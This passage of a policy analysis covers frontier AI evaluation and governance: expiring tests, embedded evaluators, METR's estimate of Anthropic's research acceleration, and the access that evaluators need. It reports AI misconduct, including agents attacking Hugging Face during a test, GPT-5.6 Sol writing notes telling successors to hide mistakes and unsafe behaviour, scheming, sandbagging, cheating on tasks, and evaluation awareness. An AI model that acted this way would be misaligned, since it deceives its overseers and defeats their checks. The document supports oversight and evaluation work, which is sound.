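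Rules limited to public products miss what happens inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so monitoring customers would not have caught them. ARI proposes that companies file quarterly reports with the government on how far they have automated their own research, plus extra reports after material changes. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before using a new frontier model internally and to publish reports of serious incidents.

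The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US agencies' October guidance on incidents is voluntary. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory reporting to Congress could win a veto-proof majority, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls.

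### Rules about the tests themselves

Gasser and co-authors, in Issues in Science and Technology, propose governing the tests as well as the models. They recommend using several measures, each covering one aspect of a system, regularly reviewing whether each measure still tracks the risk, and setting an expiry date for every major evaluation framework. A reviewer would look for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the top systems, leaked test material, and benchmark gains that do not show up in real use. Action therefore depends on data about how well the test itself is working.

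Using several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests will miss the model in fewer than 1% of cases. If the tests always miss the same models, for example because those models recognise all three tests and underperform, the rate stays at 20%. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, these errors are independent, and any single flag triggers safeguards, about 27% of harmless models will be put under safeguards. A rule that requires several tests must state how to combine the results, or developers could choose the result they prefer.

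If a test expires before its replacement is ready, the regulator has no current test to apply. This could happen often, since OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro within months of recommending it. The regulator could keep using the old test, but then the expiry date has little effect. It could suspend the duty until a new test exists, but that would reward developers for letting tests decay. Or it could treat every new model as above the threshold in the meantime, which protects the public and gives developers a reason to pay for a replacement, but also makes safeguards compulsory for harmless models.

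When a test expires, it is probably best to let only its reassuring results expire. A model's success on a dangerous task still counts after the test saturates, unless the score came from leaked answers or a faulty task. A failure is weaker evidence, and it counts for even less once better harnesses appear. Until a replacement test is ready, regulators could refuse to relax existing safeguards on the basis of expired results. New models would get at least the safeguards of the developer's strongest current model. Regulators could avoid most of the gap between tests by running the old and new ones side by side for a few months before the old one expires.

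Fixed expiry dates also suit a fast-moving field badly, because a test may stop being valid well before its date or remain sound after it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when a key condition fails, as might happen when a developer gives its model new tools. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring developers to describe what would undermine their case for a model's safety. No regulator is known to have set expiry dates for frontier capability tests.

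### Which designs withstand which failures

In the table, "yes" means that a rule keeps working despite the problem at the top of the column.

| Design | Tests saturate or contain errors | The model cheats or recognises a test | Ability grows after training | The danger arises inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute trigger | Yes | Yes | No | Only if duties start before release |
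| Revenue or spending trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if duties cover internal use |
| Cap on research compute | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it limits later training but not users' tools | Yes |
| Perplexity limit | Partly, since leaked text distorts it | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Safety case based on safeguards | Yes | For misuse, but much less for a model acting on its own | Partly, since a stronger model may need stronger safeguards | Only if it covers internal use |
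| Staged release | Yes | Partly, since a model may behave well until it has wider access | Yes, if monitoring continues | No |
| Wait before use in AI research | Yes, if only the model's age counts | Partly, since researchers still have to study the model | Partly | Yes |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Yes | Partly, since a model may hide what it does | Yes | Only if it covers internal use |
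| Several tests with expiry rules | Partly | Only if the tests fail in different ways | Yes, if new tools trigger a review | Only if it covers internal models |

The most useful combination of rules starts with duties based on company size, which regulators can impose without scoring any model. Default safeguards protect the public while the evidence is unclear, staged release limits how many people a mistake can reach, and incident reports show when the safeguards fail. These rules still miss research inside the company unless the reporting duties cover internal use. Compute disclosures would give auditors an independent check on those reports. Expiry rules stop a developer from relaxing its safeguards because of an old test result.

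Other combinations of rules add less than they seem to because the rules share the same gap. A training-compute threshold and a perplexity limit both miss capability gains from tools and later training. Neither staged release nor customer monitoring covers a model that the company never releases.

Compute caps, waiting periods and perplexity limits postpone the need to measure capability, because someone must eventually decide when to lift them. The delay can be worthwhile if people use it to build better tests. Authorities would need a measurement from the start to enforce a ban or Amodei's proposal, which would let them block models that lack safeguards matched to their capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress with a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". To enforce the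 bill, officials would have to recognise such a system before anyone built or released it, using tests that the system might defeat.

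## Can evaluators working inside a company supply the missing evidence?

An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who has nearly the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. They can see how the company trained a model, how its researchers use the model, and what the model's unreleased successors can do. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. By then, METR had spent a month inside Anthropic studying how fast Anthropic's research was progressing.

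### Why the finished model may show too little

In a post of 29 September, Apollo Research argued that tests of a model's final version could not have caught incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluation awareness also weakens final tests, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May.

Training may also remove the signs that a test looks for. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developer. A scheming model could pass every final test if it chose carefully when to act on those aims and nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. The tendency might have been easy to see halfway through training, before later training hid it.

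Something milder already happened while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. The model started writing notes that told its successors to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI found this itself and published it. An evaluator who received only the finished model might have missed it.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has seen a scheming model of this kind outside experiments, so nobody can check whether a given test would find one. Apollo also plans to run these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. Still, the assessments can run alongside training without delaying a release, so they would be worth trying even with only a modest chance of finding something that final tests miss.

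### What a training-run assessment examines

Apollo describes three forms of assessment, which need different kinds of access.

| Form | What the evaluator sees | What it could reveal | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Versions of the model saved during training, with their written reasoning | A tendency that appeared and later dropped out of view | Rivals could train their own models on the reasoning if a lot of it leaked |
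| Data inspection | Training examples, practice tasks, reward signals and records of the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, and whether one faulty dataset or many tasks caused it | The evaluator learns methods that it cannot forget |
| Process review | A log of the changes staff made during training and their reasons | Whether repeated repairs taught the model to look good | Smaller, because the developer can redact the log |

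The process review covers a problem that no test of the model can reveal. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the company has in effect trained the model to write reassuring reasoning, and reading it no longer helps anyone detect danger. Apollo concedes that nobody knows how many fixes are too many.

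Developers can protect bulk data by having evaluators work on company machines and limiting how much they can copy out. These limits don't protect an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo therefore suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Developers could run an evaluator's tests on their own checkpoints right away, but an evaluator who cannot query the model would struggle to investigate odd results.

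### From one model to the whole company

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a broader plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The first outcome was METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, which covers February and March.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR looked at what harm AI agents could do inside a company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. Assessing opportunity helps when a capability result is unclear, because an agent is less dangerous if the company leaves it no opportunity to act.

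METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. In a comparison of the four, a company may therefore look better because it let METR publish less.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The assessment at Anthropic was about the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly between rounds of tests.

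METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's list of what else it saw, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

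METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate rests partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The access changed this figure because METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure was higher because it added the newer models. METR's November update covered public models, so it could not have detected this difference.

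The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain about this and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Employees using the best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the answers came from quick polls on Slack and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if correct, the figure would be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI made about 55% of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, for example because researchers still had to wait for experiments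 to finish, the whole process would go about twice as fast.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

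METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times as more data came in, and its staff disagreed. This level of access let METR make a much better-informed estimate than outsiders could, but its plausible range still ran from 1.3 to 3.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

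This dependence on METR matters more because much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers must trust both that METR reported the documents honestly and that it chose the right interpretation, and an equally careful reader of the same documents might have chosen differently.

Redactions do not always have this effect. OpenAI removed material from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances that OpenAI had given. Sato told a reader on the forum LessWrong that these redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

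Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, since a research method cannot be made secret again once it is public. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell which it was doing.

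A second group of experts would help by reading the full report in confidence and checking whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Anthropic could still keep its methods from competitors. The EU's AI Office already receives confidential reports on models, and thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and the company has used a doubling of speed as its benchmark. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

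*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would have seen only the claim that the factor was below 2.

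In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' November report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

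Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up changed from at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports, to 1.7 times in the later Haiku card. The earlier figure is a lower bound, so it is consistent with a doubling but doesn't demonstrate one.

The dispute is partly about what the factor should count. Anthropic's August statement was about the speed-up due to AI, while METR's 1.9 includes acceleration from every cause. The table multiplies the part of each figure above 1 by METR's guess of 80%.

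| Estimate | Acceleration from all causes | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | about 1.3 |
| Lower end of METR's interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| METR's central estimate | 1.9 | about 1.7 |
| Upper end of METR's interval | 2.8 | about 2.4 |

If only AI's contribution counts, total acceleration has to reach 2.25 to cross the threshold. If the uncertainty around 1.9 is roughly log-normal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so wider above the estimate than below it), there is about a 40% chance that total acceleration exceeds 2 and about a 20% chance that it exceeds 2.25. These odds don't account for the disagreements over method. The estimate also depends on the choice of starting period. If Anthropic's true rate of progress before October 2025 was 10% higher than measured, the central estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7.

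Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on definitions that better measurements alone would not settle. The policy could settle most of them in advance by specifying the index, the base period, the causes that count and how long the acceleration has to last. It would also need a rule for cases where the interval includes 2, since version 3.0 dropped the old rule for unclear results.

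McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

### What came of the September pledges

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. METR's assessment began before the essay and is separate from that commitment.

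Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

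OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful attempts) | One run at first, with a second assessment only preliminarily agreed |
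| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In its pilot, Apollo Research will check a set of stated claims, an approach it recommended in September. The four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Listing the claims makes it easy to see which ones the evaluator could not check, but the evaluator may not examine problems outside the agreed list. According to thezvi, none of the four pilots covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

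OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

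Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. Evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and all the engagements are short. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised them much more. Their dismissal may make them harsh judges, but the published terms support their main point by giving evaluators less access than employees, who can usually ask any colleague a question. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Apollo regards it as a step towards broader access.

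The pilots also address only part of the missing evidence. They examine how models behave, how well OpenAI monitors them and how good its alignment tests are. This should help with evaluation awareness and hidden misbehaviour. None of the four is meant to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, so a developer with an unclear result in those areas would still need better capability tests.

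### Can a guest judge the host?

NPR describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess, and placing evaluators inside those companies could make it worse. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and one who relies on the company's staff to collect data may never learn what they left out. Two Anthropic researchers did much of the data collection for METR.

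METR's record suggests that its dependence on companies has not stopped it from criticising them. In May it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of Anthropic's staff survey, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic still gave METR access three months later. This is one evaluator and one company, and METR takes no payment for such work. It is less clear that a firm with a large contract at stake would write the same review.

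Another objection is that access to a company does not guarantee an answer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. A whole company adds still more. METR's wide range after eleven weeks fits her point. But some questions are simpler, such as whether staff ran a promised test or changed the training data after an alarming result. To answer those, an evaluator mainly needs to see the records.

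Readers also need to know how thorough an assessment was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The work at Anthropic and the OpenAI pilots all have end dates and depend on the host company for much of their evidence, so none comes near the highest level. Levels like these would stop a company from presenting a six-week visit as permanent inspection, though they would not make the evaluator more independent.

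The higher levels would take many more people. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Apollo's pilot will take about two person-years to check four claims at one company. Keeping a team of that size, six people, permanently at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 specialists, and covering biology, cyber security or compliance with company policy would take more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the field of outside assessment relatively nascent and notes that internal teams know their own systems best. The quickest way to find enough qualified evaluators would be to hire them from the developers, but this would create more of the personal ties that make Alfour doubt evaluators' independence.

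## What must developers give evaluators to keep results interpretable?

Most external evaluators query an unreleased model over the internet for a few days. Their results can mislead if the developer gives them too little time, only one version of the model, or no account of how it was trained. Readers need enough detail to notice such gaps, and they need to know whether the developer could have kept a finding out of the report.

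### Time

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had about a week or less.

Testing windows were still short in 2026. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. The AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

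Giving evaluators more time makes it less likely that readers will mistake the result of a hurried test for the limit of what the model can do. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and try simple prompts, but they usually can't design a new test, build a harness suited to the model, or repeat runs that went wrong. If a round of testing takes three working days, including reading the transcripts and fixing faults, four days allow one round and 20 allow six. If evaluators have time for only one round and discover that a task is broken or that the model cheated, they must publish a doubtful number or drop the test.

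A longer testing window requires the developer to assign staff to oversee the work and may delay the release. The model may also change within four weeks, so the evaluators could end up describing a version that nobody will use, as happened with AISI's first published result for Claude Mythos Preview.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by building their tools on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on the launch candidate. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio had several checkpoints of Sol during its assessment and based its results on the one OpenAI described as representative of the launch version. A developer could abuse this arrangement by providing the launch candidate only on the last day, so an evaluator's report should state when the evaluator had access to each version.

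### Versions of the model

SecureBio's tests of Sol show why evaluators need a version without refusals. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and in one test the model has to design sequences that would pass the screening. The launch candidate refused, which an evaluator with no other version would have recorded as a failure to do the task. The version without refusals got past one commercial screening program on most attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient for a criminal.

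Refusals can make even an ordinary score hard to interpret. SecureBio found that two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. A model that refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 24 of the other 40 correctly scores 24% if refusals count as failures and 60% if they are left out. If it knew the answers to everything it refused, its true score would be 84%. Developers can remove this ambiguity by giving evaluators a version that answers every question.

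Evaluators also need the version with safeguards, because testing the version without them can't show how well the product will resist misuse. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

Unedited reasoning text helps evaluators work out why a model succeeded or failed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered every question correctly in both versions of the main test, so it did not appear to be sandbagging. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs.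 Without the reasoning text, the perfect score would have looked like stronger evidence against sandbagging than it was.

Token probabilities let evaluators detect behaviour that is too rare to appear in ordinary runs. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

*P* = *p*1 × *p*2 × … × *p*n

If a model has a 10% chance of producing each successive token of a four-token command, it will write the whole command about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs the model 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the command, but one who can see the token probabilities can calculate the rate directly. This works only for text that the evaluator can specify in advance, so it can't give the chance that a model takes over a network, which it could do in too many ways to list.

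Being able to fine-tune a model helps evaluators avoid mistaking a hidden skill for a missing one, but fine-tuning can require more computing power and expertise than an outside group has. When OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them itself to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside experts reviewed the methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but it can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

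The deepest form of access is to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Apollo Research argues that safety training can stop a model from expressing a harmful goal without removing the goal, and that training can disguise written text more easily than activations. Apollo also wants evaluators to be able to alter activations. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Evaluators who can't alter activations may wrongly assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

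### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to several checkpoints and a version without refusals, with unedited reasoning and filters that the evaluator can turn off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Full access to activations and to the signals that adjust the model in training, and fine-tuning towards any goal |
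| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, its tools and safeguards, sensitive topics in its training data, and brief statements about internal results | Detailed methods of internal tests, and settings used when the model runs | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the harness design |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
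| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Very large gains, or a release decision that depends on the results |

In Charnock and colleagues' unofficial interpretation, the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the Code of Practice. On their scale, SecureBio's four days with Astra were too short for even Level 1, whatever else OpenAI provided. Apollo's minimum requests span all three levels, with unedited reasoning at Level 1, fine-tuning at Level 2 and full access to activations at Level 3. A single level could therefore hide a weakness in one area, so developers would do better to report model access, information and time separately.

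Matching evaluators' access to the size of the capability gain is also somewhat circular, because someone must know how capable the model is before deciding how thoroughly to test it. Developers could instead match access to the claim they want to make. To show that its model lacks a dangerous skill, a company would give evaluators the deepest access. A company that already treats its model as dangerous could focus on tests of its safeguards.

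Deeper access creates security risks. Someone with token probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and someone with activations might be able to reconstruct parts of the model itself. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works for several developers may still carry ideas from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) therefore recommends that developers share the minimum information necessary and protect their training data and weights.

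Apollo proposes instead that external evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer shows that the evaluators don't need it. This rule is easier to apply than "the minimum necessary", because outsiders can't judge what they need without knowing what exists. It also adds little secrecy risk when the developer has already built the tool. But it doesn't give evaluators evidence that the developer never collected.

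Most of the proposed protections are ordinary security measures. Evaluators can analyse a model through a controlled connection while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts can expire and log every action. For the most sensitive work, they can visit the company or use an isolated test environment. Charnock and colleagues conclude that Level 2 is clearly feasible. They are less certain about Level 3 because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have tried it on a closed model. Goodfire's pilot at OpenAI, which examines the internal workings of models during training, may provide the first experience of Level 3.

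### Information about the model and its training

Developers can provide some of the most useful information with almost no effort, such as a statement that the evaluator's findings do not conflict with the company's own results. OpenAI gave METR one for GPT-5, according to Charnock and colleagues. If METR had missed a skill that OpenAI's staff had already seen, the company would have had to admit it or make a false statement. But this kind of statement can't reveal a fault shared by both sets of tests. Finding one requires the methods and transcripts.

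Evaluators also need to know whether test material appeared in training, so that they don't mistake memorized answers for skill. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the rest. It also puts unique strings of text in its files to help trace leaks. These checks can suggest a leak, but only the developer can search the training data. OpenAI has sometimes agreed not to retain evaluators' queries, which reduces the chance that a test will leak into later training.

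Developers also need to disclose whether training included situations similar to those in a behavioural test. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing it, to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. OpenAI also explained how its "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. A good result in a situation similar to those in training is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in new ones, so readers should have had this information from the start.

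Developers should also disclose whether they trained the model to write acceptable reasoning, because such training would make the reasoning less informative. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding such training for Sol and with reporting the model's misbehaviour inside the company. Evaluators can learn what to test for from such reports, which can also contradict a test result that showed no problems.

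Finally, a developer should explain how to set up the harness. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This prevents weak results from an unsuitable harness, though evaluators should still try others. In SecureBio's tests, Sol scored about 68% on one set of difficult biology questions both with and without Codex. SecureBio published both figures, so readers could see that this score did not depend on OpenAI's software.

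### What the report has to contain

OpenAI's playbook says evaluators should state whether a test supports a claim about how capable a model is at its best, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards hold. It also says reports should describe the tasks, the tested system and its harness, the budget, and checks for problems such as cheating and leaked answers. It does not cover how to evaluate what models tend to do.

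A budget helps only if the report also shows whether performance was still improving when the budget ran out. In AISI's network tests, a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the limit. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attack costs $50 per attempt and works 2% of the time, each success costs about $2,500. Many criminals could afford that, although a 2% success rate sounds harmless.

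Evaluators also need to count refusals and cheating, explain how they scored them, and report the result under each reasonable scoring rule. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 first produced a time horizon of about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours after METR disqualified successes that came from cheating. If a safeguard had been required for time horizons of 8 hours or more, whether GPT-5.4 needed it would have depended only on the scoring rule, and a reader who saw just one of the numbers would not have known that.

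OpenAI's list omits the threshold, meaning the score that would have changed the decision. Developers or evaluators should set it before testing, as Anthropic did for its biology trial of Claude Opus 4, because people who have seen a result can easily find reasons to put the threshold on the other side of it. They should also commit in advance either to one scoring rule or to requiring that results fall on the same side of the threshold under all reasonable rules. Otherwise a developer could keep the threshold unchanged and still determine the outcome by deciding how to score cheating after seeing the results.

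Under the AEF-1 standard, as SecureBio applies it, a report also discloses funding, how long the evaluators had access, and whether a shortage of time or access affected their judgement of the risk. The STREAM standard, a reporting template by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), is meant to let developers describe their evaluations more fully without revealing dangerous details. None of these lists is enough alone, since a report could satisfy OpenAI's, for example, without mentioning that the evaluators had only four days.

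Governments are also working on guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI (2026) describes the network's guidance as support for third-party evaluators. The guidance could make their reports easier to compare, but it cannot make developers give them access.

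Full disclosure can be dangerous in biology, where a detailed account of a test may teach someone what the model knows. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes making some of these details public, sharing others only with trusted experts and keeping the rest private. Such limits are reasonable for task content and model answers, but the danger is a poor reason to withhold the number of runs, the confidence interval or the treatment of refusals, which readers need to interpret the score and which would rarely help an attacker.

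### Who can stop publication?

METR published its Sol evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it says their review changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

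Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and they classify the outputs of any model version not released to the public as confidential. A version without refusals normally stays private even after the main model is released, so an evaluator may still need permission to publish the results that are most informative about dangerous skills. The excerpts are illustrative, and METR's terms may differ.

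A right to block a report affects readers differently from a right to rewrite it. If a developer can only block reports, a reassuring report from an honest evaluator is as strong as it would have been without that right, but a missing report is harder to interpret. In a hypothetical set of 100 evaluations, 20 reach alarming conclusions and 80 do not. A tenth of each kind go unpublished for harmless reasons, and the developer blocks half of the remaining alarming reports. Of the 19 missing reports, 11 (58%) would be alarming, compared with 20% of all the evaluations.

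Readers can't fully trust published reports if the developer can rewrite them. If several groups test the same model and only one report appears, it may be the most favourable. Developers could prevent this by listing every outside group that had access and whether it was free to publish. Under SecureBio's rules, developers may identify confidential business information for removal but may not hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

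Readers have to rely on METR's statement that its conclusions about Sol are its own. The published text gives some support for this, since it includes the unflattering finding about how often Sol cheated. But readers can't tell from it whether METR softened its first draft because it knew OpenAI would review it.

### The Sol evaluation as a checklist

| Need | What METR had or reported | What remained unclear |
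|---|---|---|
| Time | METR did not publish the length of its testing window | Whether METR could have repaired tasks and repeated runs |
| Model versions | The final checkpoint and a version without refusals | How earlier checkpoints performed on METR's tasks |
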